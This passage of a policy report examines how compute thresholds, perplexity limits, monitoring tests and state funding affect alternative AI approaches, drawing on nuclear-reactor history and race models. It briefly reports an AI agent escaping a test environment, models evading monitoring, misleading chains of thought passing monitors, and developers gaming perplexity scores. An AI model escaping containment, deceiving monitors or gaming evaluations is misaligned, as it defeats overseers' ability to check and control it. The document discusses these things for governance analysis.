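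The low-compute developer could increase its training computation more than 300-fold before it reached 10^26. A threshold of this kind therefore does not impede early work on alternatives, and may even encourage it. If the duties cost $5 million a year, an investor choosing between the two smaller companies would have a modest reason to prefer the one with no duties. For the incumbent, $5 million would be a negligible expense, so the rule is unlikely to make it change paradigm.

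A compute threshold exempts an alternative kind of AI that needs large amounts of computation only in its early stages. Scientist AI might eventually take as much computation as a leading language model, and its developer would then have to meet requirements designed for language models. The developer could still train the system if it met those requirements.

### When nobody may exceed the limit

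A compute cap takes that option away. One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22.

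The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The treaty would allow another model of that size but not one much larger. The smaller language-model company would be 90 times over the limit. The alternative's developer could train the prototype but then scale it up only about threefold, which may not be enough to find out whether the idea works.

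A cap might help unusual approaches, because companies with billions of dollars and no legal way to spend them on larger runs would look for systems that learn more from less computation. Some of those systems might belong to a different paradigm. Scher and colleagues want to prevent that search. Their draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient training, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify.

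They have two main reasons. First, a cap limits capability only indirectly, so better methods weaken it. If developers became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a run at the cap could achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. Second, inspectors would enforce the treaty by tracking AI chips, and a new method might need so few chips, or such ordinary ones, that inspectors would never find it. The brain-like learner that worries Byrnes could defeat the treaty in both ways.

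This is a consistent position for anyone who thinks superintelligence built with present knowledge would probably kill everyone. Nobody has yet shown that any alternative is safe at scale, so on that view the world loses little by waiting. The draft would also keep current, safe uses of AI available in the meantime. The authors accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

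Someone who thinks the risk is lower, or that Scientist AI is a promising way to reduce it, should see a much bigger drawback to this treaty. A licensing law may discourage developers from trying a new approach, but the treaty would make some attempts illegal. An exception for safety research would be hard to write, because a better way of estimating probabilities from data could make a monitor more reliable and also make an ordinary model more capable. Officials would have to guess which use would matter more.

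A cap could also protect incumbents if they kept selling models they had trained before it took effect. An entrant limited to 10^24 FLOP would then compete with older models trained with 100 times as much compute.

### Powerful models below the threshold

A threshold that only triggers duties burdens an entrant much less than a cap does, but it also misses more danger. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that some of these models advanced the frontier and that many used far fewer operations than that (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

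Legislators had these models in mind when they chose the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer because of its larger models, in which case some duties would apply to the company. But California requires a report before release only for models above the threshold. Anthropic would not have to publish one before selling a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, even if it were the most capable model in the world.

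The exemption that protects a promising alternative therefore also covers some of the most capable language models in the world, and it would cover a dangerous kind of AI that needed little compute. The size of a training run does not indicate whether the resulting system has goals or whether people can tell what it is doing.

One remedy is to lower the compute threshold to 10^25, as in the bill David Sacks attributed to Anthropic, and add a spending test. According to 24/7 Wall St., Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, so the spending test would meet part of his objection. Together, the two changes would cover more of an efficient incumbent's models and still exempt the hypothetical alternative, which used 3 × 10^23. They would miss a small laboratory that built something dangerous cheaply. To cover that case, a regulator needs the power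 to designate particular models, as the European Commission has.

### OpenAI's proposal to measure prediction instead

Another remedy is to measure what the training achieved. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to do this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, so developers should track how well it predicts. His measure is *perplexity*, which is lower for a model that predicts text better.

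Suppose a passage contains four tokens. Before seeing each one, a model estimates how likely every possible token is, and it gives the four correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/256 for the whole passage. Perplexity is the inverse of that number, adjusted for length by taking the fourth root because there are four tokens:

perplexity = 256^(1/4) = 4

On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

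*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of roughly 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss in that range is a perplexity of about 2.

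He wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until people are better able to understand and monitor AI. This would be a voluntary commitment between companies, and he does not specify the first limit.

Perplexity has an important advantage over counting operations. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train would get a lower perplexity from the same computation, so the limit would still apply to it. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) said perplexity was much better than compute alone because efficiency gains seem to drive much of the acceleration in AI research. A limit on perplexity would have taken Anthropic's efficient models into account.

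Comparing two companies' perplexities is hard because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. If a second company split the same passage into eight shorter tokens and its model also gave the whole passage a probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be 256^(1/8), or 2. The two models predict the passage equally well, but the second appears to be much closer to the limit. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) raises this objection on behalf of Anthropic, whose models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment would be easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. The adjustment probably would be easy, since dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the difference. Davidmanheim's complaint was that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its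 rivals to point out why its rule is unfair.

Anthropic could make that complaint and expect an answer within hours, but a laboratory with a new kind of AI might not be included in the discussions.

### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own scores, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the details.

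The main problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining and leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. Another pair of models is even more awkward for the proposal:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |
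| o3 | Higher | 149 |

Since a model with lower loss counts as more advanced, a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz found the same weakness in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity would have reflected almost none of the progress between them. He adds that pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, which makes the measure more useful now than it would have been in 2025.

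Developers could also cheat by altering training so that a model predicts the test passages a little worse but is just as good at programming. Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, but agrees that a company could quite easily sabotage its score on a known set of text.

The most important objection for alternative paradigms is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's related concern that laboratories could use the time they gained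 to find better ways to train.

LawZero's Scientist AI is supposed to be safe because it gets very good at prediction and never learns to pursue results. A perplexity limit would encourage the opposite, because it would restrict improvements in prediction but not training to pursue results. It could therefore stop a developer from making a goal-free predictor more accurate while allowing a rival to turn a weaker predictor into a more capable agent.

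Kaplan has a commercial interest here because Anthropic relies heavily on reinforcement learning, and a limit that covered it might slow the company down. But he suggests using other measures alongside perplexity, including a model's overall capability after all its training, so a limit based on his advice would cover reinforcement learning too.

Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman goes further and argues that limiting the models themselves is a bad way to slow AI down, because companies would keep collecting better methods and could use them all as soon as the limit lifted. He would rather cap computing power. His reasoning is close to MIRI's and raises the same difficulty for alternatives, because some of the methods he worries about might also be needed for a safer kind of AI.

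### Systems that do not predict text

Perplexity is only defined for a system that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. LeCun's world models predict a compact description of what they observe, so they have no perplexity score. An engineer could calculate a similar score for a model that assigns probabilities to video, but a score of 0.69 would not mean the same thing for video as it does for text. The Predictor in Scientist AI estimates whether statements are true, so it would need a different scale.

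An industry agreement could handle such a system in one of three ways. It could exempt anything without a text score, which would leave developers free to build world models but create a loophole for dangerous ones. It could forbid advanced systems that have no score, which would exclude some alternatives without anyone examining their safety. Or it could require the developer to add a component that predicts text, so that testers could score the system. That would take time and money, and the score might have little to do with the rest of the system's abilities.

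Human beings illustrate the last problem. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people were consistently worse at this task than even fairly small language models of the time, yet people can plan a burglary or run a company. An AI that learned more like a human might also have an unimpressive perplexity and still be very capable.

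The language model in a guaranteed safe AI system would have an ordinary perplexity score, but that score would be the same whether or not a verifier checked every action. A limit based only on the score would therefore apply equally to the developer with or without the verifier.

Kaplan's other suggestions suit unfamiliar systems better. Besides overall capability, he would track how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Both measures could apply to a world model or a brain-like learner, though someone would have to design the tests. Overall capability is harder to compare across paradigms, because most existing tests require a system that can read a question and write an answer.

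### Making monitoring the first test

Pachocki's employer, OpenAI, took up his idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

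A test of whether people can monitor a system is a better starting point than perplexity for anyone who wants to keep other paradigms possible, because it concerns safety and applies to any design. Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI both make it easier for people to check what a system will do before it acts, so their developers should have an advantage on this test.

They could lose that advantage, depending on how the test is designed. Pachocki cites a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors as an example of the progress he wants to see. If the test required a readable chain of thought, a system that people could check in some other way would fail, and a language model with fluent but misleading reasoning might pass. A fairer test would be to hide a known fault in each system and see whether its monitors could find it by any method.

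It also matters whether each developer has to pass the test separately. Pachocki writes about "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior", which suggests one milestone for the whole industry. Suppose every company stopped at the same limit, and one of them built an alternative that outsiders could monitor reliably. Under an industry-wide milestone, that company might have to wait until people could monitor everyone else's language models too. If each developer had to pass separately, it could go ahead while the others waited, and they would have a strong commercial reason to copy its approach. Altman and Brockman's version seems closer to having each developer pass separately.

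An entrant might benefit from either version at first, because it starts far below the frontier and a fixed limit would give it time to catch up while the leaders waited. But OpenAI has not proposed where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. It argues that shared rules are necessary because a company that is cautious alone falls behind, and says that pausing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, had "a real competitive cost". A small laboratory that agreed to stop would face the same setback with much less money to recover from it.

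## Checking what state backing does to rival approaches

A government can handicap a new entrant by funding a rival's design, even if it imposes no duties on the entrant. The best-documented case is the light-water reactor. The US Navy paid to develop it to get better submarines, and by the mid-1960s American utilities were buying almost no other kind of reactor.

### How a submarine engine came to power cities

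In the 1950s nobody knew which kind of reactor would generate the cheapest electricity. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) cites estimates of 6.4 and 6.8 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour for two types of light-water reactor. The estimates were 6.5 for a fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it burns, and 10.3 for a sodium-graphite reactor. The engineer who summarized these figures warned that even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error.

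The Navy wanted reactors for its submarines because diesel engines need air, so diesel submarines could not stay deep for long. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, wanted something compact and reliable, and he chose a light-water reactor before engineers had finished studying the alternatives. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in one submarine, the USS Seawolf. John Lindberg writes in Nuclear Engineering International that this design had better characteristics than light water but was less reliable.

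Rickover's choice gave Westinghouse and General Electric years of paid practice. According to Cowan, shipyards had launched 13 nuclear ships by the end of 1960 and were building another 33.

The design came into civilian use partly because the government shelved a plan for an aircraft-carrier reactor. Rickover's team adapted that work for a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had wanted more research first but lost the argument.

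General Electric then began selling complete light-water plants at a fixed price, and Westinghouse copied the offer. The Oyster Creek station, announced in 1963, promised electricity at 4 mills, 60 percent less than the AEC had quoted a year earlier. According to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), commissioned by the US Energy Department, the two companies lost heavily on the 14 plants they sold this way. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect the owner of a neglected technology to subsidize early buyers like this, but here the owners of the leading technology did.

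In 1968 the average light-water reactor on order was meant to produce 926 megawatts, but the largest that had been running for at least a year produced 200. European buyers took the rush of American orders as evidence that light-water reactors worked. Americans were then encouraged when Europeans gave up their own gas-cooled designs, although US subsidies in Europe covered only designs tested in the United States.

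Other designs arrived too late for this market. A high-temperature gas-cooled reactor at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, started up in 1967, when utilities had already ordered dozens of light-water plants. Cowan thinks that builders' experience widened light water's lead, and cites an estimate that the first completed plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent. But Gillespie and colleagues found that actual construction costs rose throughout the period, so experience can't have made light water cheaper overall. The subsidies and buyers' belief that light water had already won probably mattered more.

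The state also helped through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what a plant's owner would have to pay after an accident. Westinghouse had told Congress that it could not risk its financial stability without such protection. Even the lowest estimate of the Act's value through 2005, about $14 billion, exceeds the $12.7 billion that the AEC is known to have spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972. Although the Act was not written for one design, most of the benefit went to light-water reactors because utilities built those.

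### The reactor that lost to another alternative

The molten-salt reactor, which uses liquid fuel, also began as a military project. The Air Force wanted a nuclear-powered bomber, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small molten-salt reactor for nine days in November 1954. When interest in the bomber faded, the laboratory got $2 million a year to adapt the idea for power stations. MacPherson, who directed the programme until 1960, recounts this history in *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure* (1985).

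In 1959 a panel of outside experts compared three liquid-fuel reactor designs and judged molten salt the most likely to be technically feasible. The Atomic Energy Commission dropped the other two. Oak Ridge then built the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, which operated from 1965 to 1969.

By then the AEC wanted breeders. In 1962 it had recommended two kinds to the president, the molten-salt breeder and a fast breeder cooled by liquid metal. Supporters of the fast breeder immediately proposed a large national programme. MacPherson and his colleagues decided to wait until their experiment had worked, which they thought prudent. By the time they were ready, the fast breeder had laboratories and contractors in many states, and nobody in Washington wanted to fund a competitor.

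In 1972 Oak Ridge asked for $350 million over 11 years, or about $32 million a year, while the fast breeder was on course to get about $400 million a year by 1975. The government rejected the proposal and told the laboratory to stop in January 1973. It revived the programme a year later, rejected a second proposal for about $720 million, and closed the programme for good in 1976.

The government had backed one alternative to light water, the fast breeder, and underfunded another, molten salt, so light water did not directly displace molten salt. Money set aside for alternatives can also lock in the wrong one, and the fast breeder turned out badly. Ramana (2022), in *Molten salt reactors were trouble in the 1960s*, recounts that Fermi-1, the only commercial fast breeder in the United States, partly melted down in 1966. France's much larger Superphénix produced less than 8 percent of the electricity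 it could have generated at full power.

### Whether the losing designs were safer

Cowan writes that light water "is considered inferior to other technologies". He defines the superior technology as the one that would bring the greatest net benefits if it were the only survivor, so safety is only part of the comparison. Some of his evidence is about reliability. Heavy-water reactors, such as Canada's, had the better average record up to 1987.

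Molten salt reactors have safety advantages. The salts remain stable at high temperatures and have very low vapor pressure, so the reactor does not need the high pressure that could drive radioactive material out of a damaged light-water plant. Radioactive gases also leave the liquid fuel continuously instead of building up as they do in solid fuel rods.

Ramana, a long-standing critic of nuclear power, thinks the experiment's record should have discouraged people. The reactor ran about 40 percent of the time and shut down 225 times, with only 58 of those shutdowns planned. The alloy that contained the fuel became brittle and cracked. In the 1990s, researchers found that uranium had moved to other parts of the closed facility, where it could have started an accidental chain reaction.

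MacPherson replies to some of this in his history. Later work at Oak Ridge showed that tellurium, a fission product, caused the cracks, and that engineers could control it by adjusting the salt's chemistry. Oak Ridge also found an alloy that resisted the brittleness and a way to capture tritium, a radioactive gas that passes through hot metal. The official evaluation that helped end the programme dates from 1972, before the cracking and tritium solutions were known. Ramana is not persuaded, because Idaho National Laboratory, reviewing materials in 2018, could still only recommend starting a systematic development programme.

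Interruptions in a small experiment are evidence about reliability more than about harm to the public. No one has tested the improved chemistry in a full-sized power station. The dispute continues because the programme ended before anyone built the next reactor. If a government stops funding an alternative early, it may never find out whether that was a mistake.

Gillespie and colleagues make the best case that state backing didn't shut out better reactors. The US Atomic Energy Commission ran about twenty experimental reactors of many types, then helped utilities build demonstration plants. They conclude that light water was the most economical and reliable in both rounds, while sodium, organic-liquid and fast-breeder plants failed. The government may therefore have tested the options and kept the best, but light water entered those tests with the Navy's money and engineers behind it, so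 the results partly reflect the head start that Cowan describes.

This history supports the worry that an agency can choose a design for its own good reasons and other buyers then adopt it for purposes nobody tested it for. It doesn't prove the broader claim that state backing deprived the world of a safer reactor. Lindberg suggests that a rival can sometimes avoid being shut out by starting in a niche, such as treating nuclear waste or heating buildings. AI equivalents might be a DNA machine with a verifier, or LawZero's monitor, and a government could be the first customer for either.

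### When a subsidy makes disaster more likely

State backing also affects how carefully developers work, including those that get no money. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), using a mathematical model of a race to build AI. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so in a race between two developers, one with twice the other's performance wins two times in three. A disaster harms everyone, including the winner.

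Two equations describe what the computing power buys:

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that computing power is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow as more of it is used. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 10 percent chance of one. The most important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

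Suppose α and β are both 0.5, θ is 2, and a subsidy lets a developer quadruple both kinds of spending, which doubles performance. The extra safety work doubles s, but the higher performance divides it by four, so the odds of avoiding disaster fall from 9 to 4.5 and the chance of disaster rises from 10 to about 18 percent. If θ were 0.5, the same subsidy would cut the chance of disaster to about 7 percent. When all developers are identical and pay the same price, cheaper computing power reduces the risk only if θ is less than α/β.

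A small subsidy to a single developer can raise the risk, unless θ is low, because the race continues with more capable systems. As the subsidy grows, rivals eventually can barely compete, and the favored developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. In the model, the chance of disaster then falls towards zero. A government might therefore do more harm with a modest subsidy than with a huge one or none.

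Backing the most cautious developer does not always make a disaster less likely. Jensen and colleagues tested this policy by letting developers disagree about A, with the cautious one believing safety is expensive and its rival believing it is cheap. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, backing the cautious developer is better than backing its rival. But backing a developer that is only somewhat more cautious often makes a disaster more likely. If every developer can cause a disaster, the cautious one may not be the better choice even when the disagreement is large.

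They also tried defining the more cautious developer as the one that thinks a disaster would be worse. Under many conditions, it was then better to subsidize the *less* cautious developer. If the more cautious developer gets the subsidy, its rival lowers its safety standards to keep up. Subsidizing the less cautious developer instead eases the pressure on it, and the more cautious one doesn't lower its own standards much.

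These results come from solving the equations at many selected values, which is weaker evidence than a proof. Developers in the model cannot enter or leave the race, and they care about safety only because a disaster would make them lose money or the prize. The result for a huge subsidy fails if developers value powerful AI for its own sake, as many say they do.

The four main results never give one developer a lower θ than another, although the equations would allow it, and this is their most important omission for alternative paradigms. If Scientist AI became safer as it became more capable, as its designers expect, its θ would be low or even negative. Jensen and colleagues add that a developer who cared purely about safety would not behave like those in the model. LawZero is closer to that kind of developer than a company is. Their finding is therefore a stronger warning against choosing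 the slightly more careful of two incumbents than against funding LawZero.

### Contests for a national champion

The rules of three recent contests differ a great deal in what they let a developer build.

| | EU: Frontier AI Grand Challenge | South Korea: Independent AI Foundation Model project | Germany: Next Frontier AI Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Groups led by an EU-controlled company with experience of models above 100 billion parameters | Korean companies and consortia | Teams from anywhere in Europe |
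| What they must build | A general-purpose model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters | A foundation model trained from scratch | Something at least ten times better on one important measure |
| What they get | Up to 2.5 percent of Europe's shared supercomputing capacity for a year | Graphics chips and data | Up to €26.5 million |
| Number chosen | One | Five at first, three by August 2026 | Ten at first, up to three at the end |

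The European call comes closest to prescribing one kind of AI. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) gives the minimum model size and recommends mixture-of-experts, a design common in large language models that uses only part of the network for each token. The experience requirement, described in Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*, was probably a bigger obstacle. Applicants had two months, which was too short for a team that had never trained a model of 100 billion parameters to train one and qualify.

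A developer with a different approach would have struggled to meet either the size or the eligibility requirement. V-JEPA 2, a world model that LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, has about 1.2 billion parameters, roughly 1/330 of the required minimum. LawZero is a Canadian non-profit, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* specifies industrial companies established in the EU.

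An earlier EU contest was even more explicit. Its rules, as published by Malta's digital innovation authority, MDIA, asked for a language model with at least 30 billion parameters that followed the best known formulas for scaling. That contest could choose up to four proposals. The later one used looser wording but allowed fewer winners.

In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). A large language model is a sensible choice for this, much as light-water reactors were for submarines. The model could even help some alternatives, because LawZero could adapt an open language model for its first monitor.

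South Korea requires teams in its national AI foundation model race to do original work, but only within the current paradigm. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), each team must develop its own architecture, data and learning process and train the whole model from scratch. The aim is independence from foreign suppliers, which a Korean copy of the usual design would achieve.

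The scoring narrows the choice further. In the second round, benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, experts for 35 and users for 25, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). One of the benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, tests language models. A world model that could not take such tests could have earned at most 60 points.

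High benchmark scores did not guarantee a place either. The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026) reports that Motif scored 47 on that index, against 37, 35 and 31 for the three remaining teams, but was eliminated in August. Motif appealed and asked for the detailed scores. An entrant with an unusual design would need those scores even more, because without them it could not tell whether the experts had found a fault in its system or had not understood it.

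South Korea does review its choices often. It eliminated two teams in January 2026, opened another place that they could apply for, and cut a third team in August. According to Money Today (2026), the ministry was already considering a major restructuring that day because Korean models were far behind the world's best. A restructuring could give other approaches a chance, or the government could use it to give more computing power to fewer companies.

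### The United States and China

The two countries with the strongest AI industries have relied less on contests and more on contracts and investment. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, largely to develop AI agents for national security. Like Rickover, the department wanted something that worked soon. Only language models could provide such agents, so it didn't need to specify an approach.

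Other American programmes are broader. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, is meant to let AI agents and models trained on scientific data use the Energy Department's supercomputers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research into new paradigms, but the aim was to advance AI's capabilities, and the plan specified no funding.

China also backs several approaches at once. In March 2025 state-owned investors in Hangzhou invested 1 billion yuan, about $140 million, in Zhipu, which builds language models. That August the State Council promised, in its plan for spreading AI through the economy, to support the exploration of several technical routes and new model architectures. Public money also supports the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, argues that AI should learn from small amounts of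 data and act on values of its own. This approach departs clearly from the current paradigm, but it is the opposite of what LawZero considers safe.

These measures favor the current paradigm wherever an official has to show results within a year or two, even though none of them sets a minimum number of parameters.

### Public money for other approaches

Germany's contest takes the opposite approach to the European rule. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, excluded incremental improvements to existing architectures and asked for new architectures, training methods or kinds of data (SPRIND, *THE VISION*, 2026). The winners' work includes world models for robots and systems that keep learning from every interaction (SPRIND, *TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI*, 2026). One project is closer to the mainstream, since its goal is to make large language models more efficient.

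SPRIND awards the money in stages. Ten teams get up to €3 million each, six of them can each get another €8 million, and three can then each get €15.5 million more. The total is €124.5 million if every place is filled. A jury decides who continues, so SPRIND can drop a failing idea after spending €3 million on it. The final three will still need much more to compete at full scale, and SPRIND plans to help each of them raise up to €1 billion.

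SPRIND's examples of improvement are data efficiency, energy use and continual learning. A safer system could win only if it was also ten times better at something else. A system that kept learning from experience after release could be harder to test and might resemble the brain-like learner that worries Byrnes. The contest will probably add variety, but any gain in safety would be accidental.

In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme led by David Dalrymple, first author on the guaranteed safe AI proposal. One part would develop mathematical tools, and another, TA2, would use machine learning to turn them into a general method for producing AI with guarantees. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists £18 million for a single founding team to lead TA2's second phase.

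ARIA never made that award. It cancelled the selection and expanded the work on tools, which had concentrated on controlling physical systems, to include software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI. According to ARIA (2025), an account of the decision published that November, a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The programme's director quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the change in one call. Dalrymple later became a technical adviser.

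ARIA's new plan, set out in its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, is an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work, with cybersecurity as an early application. These agents can be ordinary language models. In one example from the thesis, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a job estimated to take a person 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA has therefore moved from funding a new way to build safe AI towards making incumbents' models easier to check.

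That was a reasonable decision if commercial models had become good enough at proofs, because spending £18 million to train another would have added little. It also shows that a public agency can change course in weeks, whereas the fast breeder kept receiving funding for years. But Britain now has one fewer attempt at an alternative, and the programme has so far produced tools and trials with industrial partners, not a general AI system with a guarantee.

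Canada and Germany have promised LawZero up to C$300 million, the largest public commitment to an alternative approach meant mainly for safety. That maximum is about seven times what LawZero started with and more than Canada offered Cohere. The commitment is too recent to have produced anything, so LawZero's main results are still the theorem and the safety case it published beforehand.

### Questions to ask of a programme

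*Who may apply?* If an agency requires experience with large models as evidence of competence, only developers in the current paradigm can qualify. The agency could accept good experiments at several small sizes instead. It also matters whether non-profits, universities and foreign teams can lead a bid, since the developers most interested in safety may not be companies.

*What must the funded developers build?* A target leaves the method open if it specifies a result, such as reliable translation between 24 languages, rather than a design, such as a model with 400 billion parameters. The benchmarks deserve as much attention as the call for proposals, because developers will still build chatbots if their work is judged by a chatbot test, even when the call itself is neutral.

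One thing to check is how the state divides access to its computers. A single winner may need most of the machines to train a competitive model. But if the EU had reserved a tenth of EUROPA's 2.5 percent for smaller projects, several teams could have tested other ideas, and EUROPA would still have had the other 90 percent of the prize. Access also has to last long enough for teams to adapt their software to the machines, which takes longer for an unusual design.

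*Who will review the choice, and when?* The review has to come before other agencies and companies commit to the chosen approach, and while at least one rival still has the staff and equipment to take over. It also needs an independent reviewer. The 1972 evaluation of the molten-salt breeder didn't have one, because the AEC's reactor division, which produced it, was already running the rival fast-breeder programme.

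## Estimating the safety gained from having fewer developers

A policy that shuts out some alternatives might still be worth having if the remaining developers were much safer. Supporters expect that fewer developers would race less, be easier to inspect, agree more easily and give thieves fewer places to steal a model from. They also argue that fewer developers would make fewer catastrophic mistakes.

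A policy can deliver one of these benefits without the others. If a licensing law cut the number of developers from six to two, inspectors would have less to do, but the remaining two might still race each other as hard as before.

### A model of the race

A well-known model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. A number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has four other variables:

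- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- *s* is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- µ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

Each team's score is its capability *c* minus its safety level *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds. Suppose a careful team has a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9, so it scores 0.3. A less capable team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.4 scores 0.5 and wins, and the chance of disaster is then 60 percent.

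Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others do. If a team lowers *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also loses ε/*n*, because it wins one time in *n* and is then more likely to cause a disaster. When no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the gain and the loss balance at

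*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

up to a maximum of 1. With µ at 1 and *e* at 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five choose a safety level of 0.4.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *e* at 0.5, the chances of disaster are:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
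|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk. They lower it only when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is unlikely to be a weak one. The bottom row, where extra teams always raise the risk, is probably closest to the real industry because AI companies publish benchmark scores, although they keep their newest models to themselves for a while.

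Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Inspection might therefore make the race more dangerous if the inspector published what each laboratory could do. A regulator could avoid this by keeping the results confidential.

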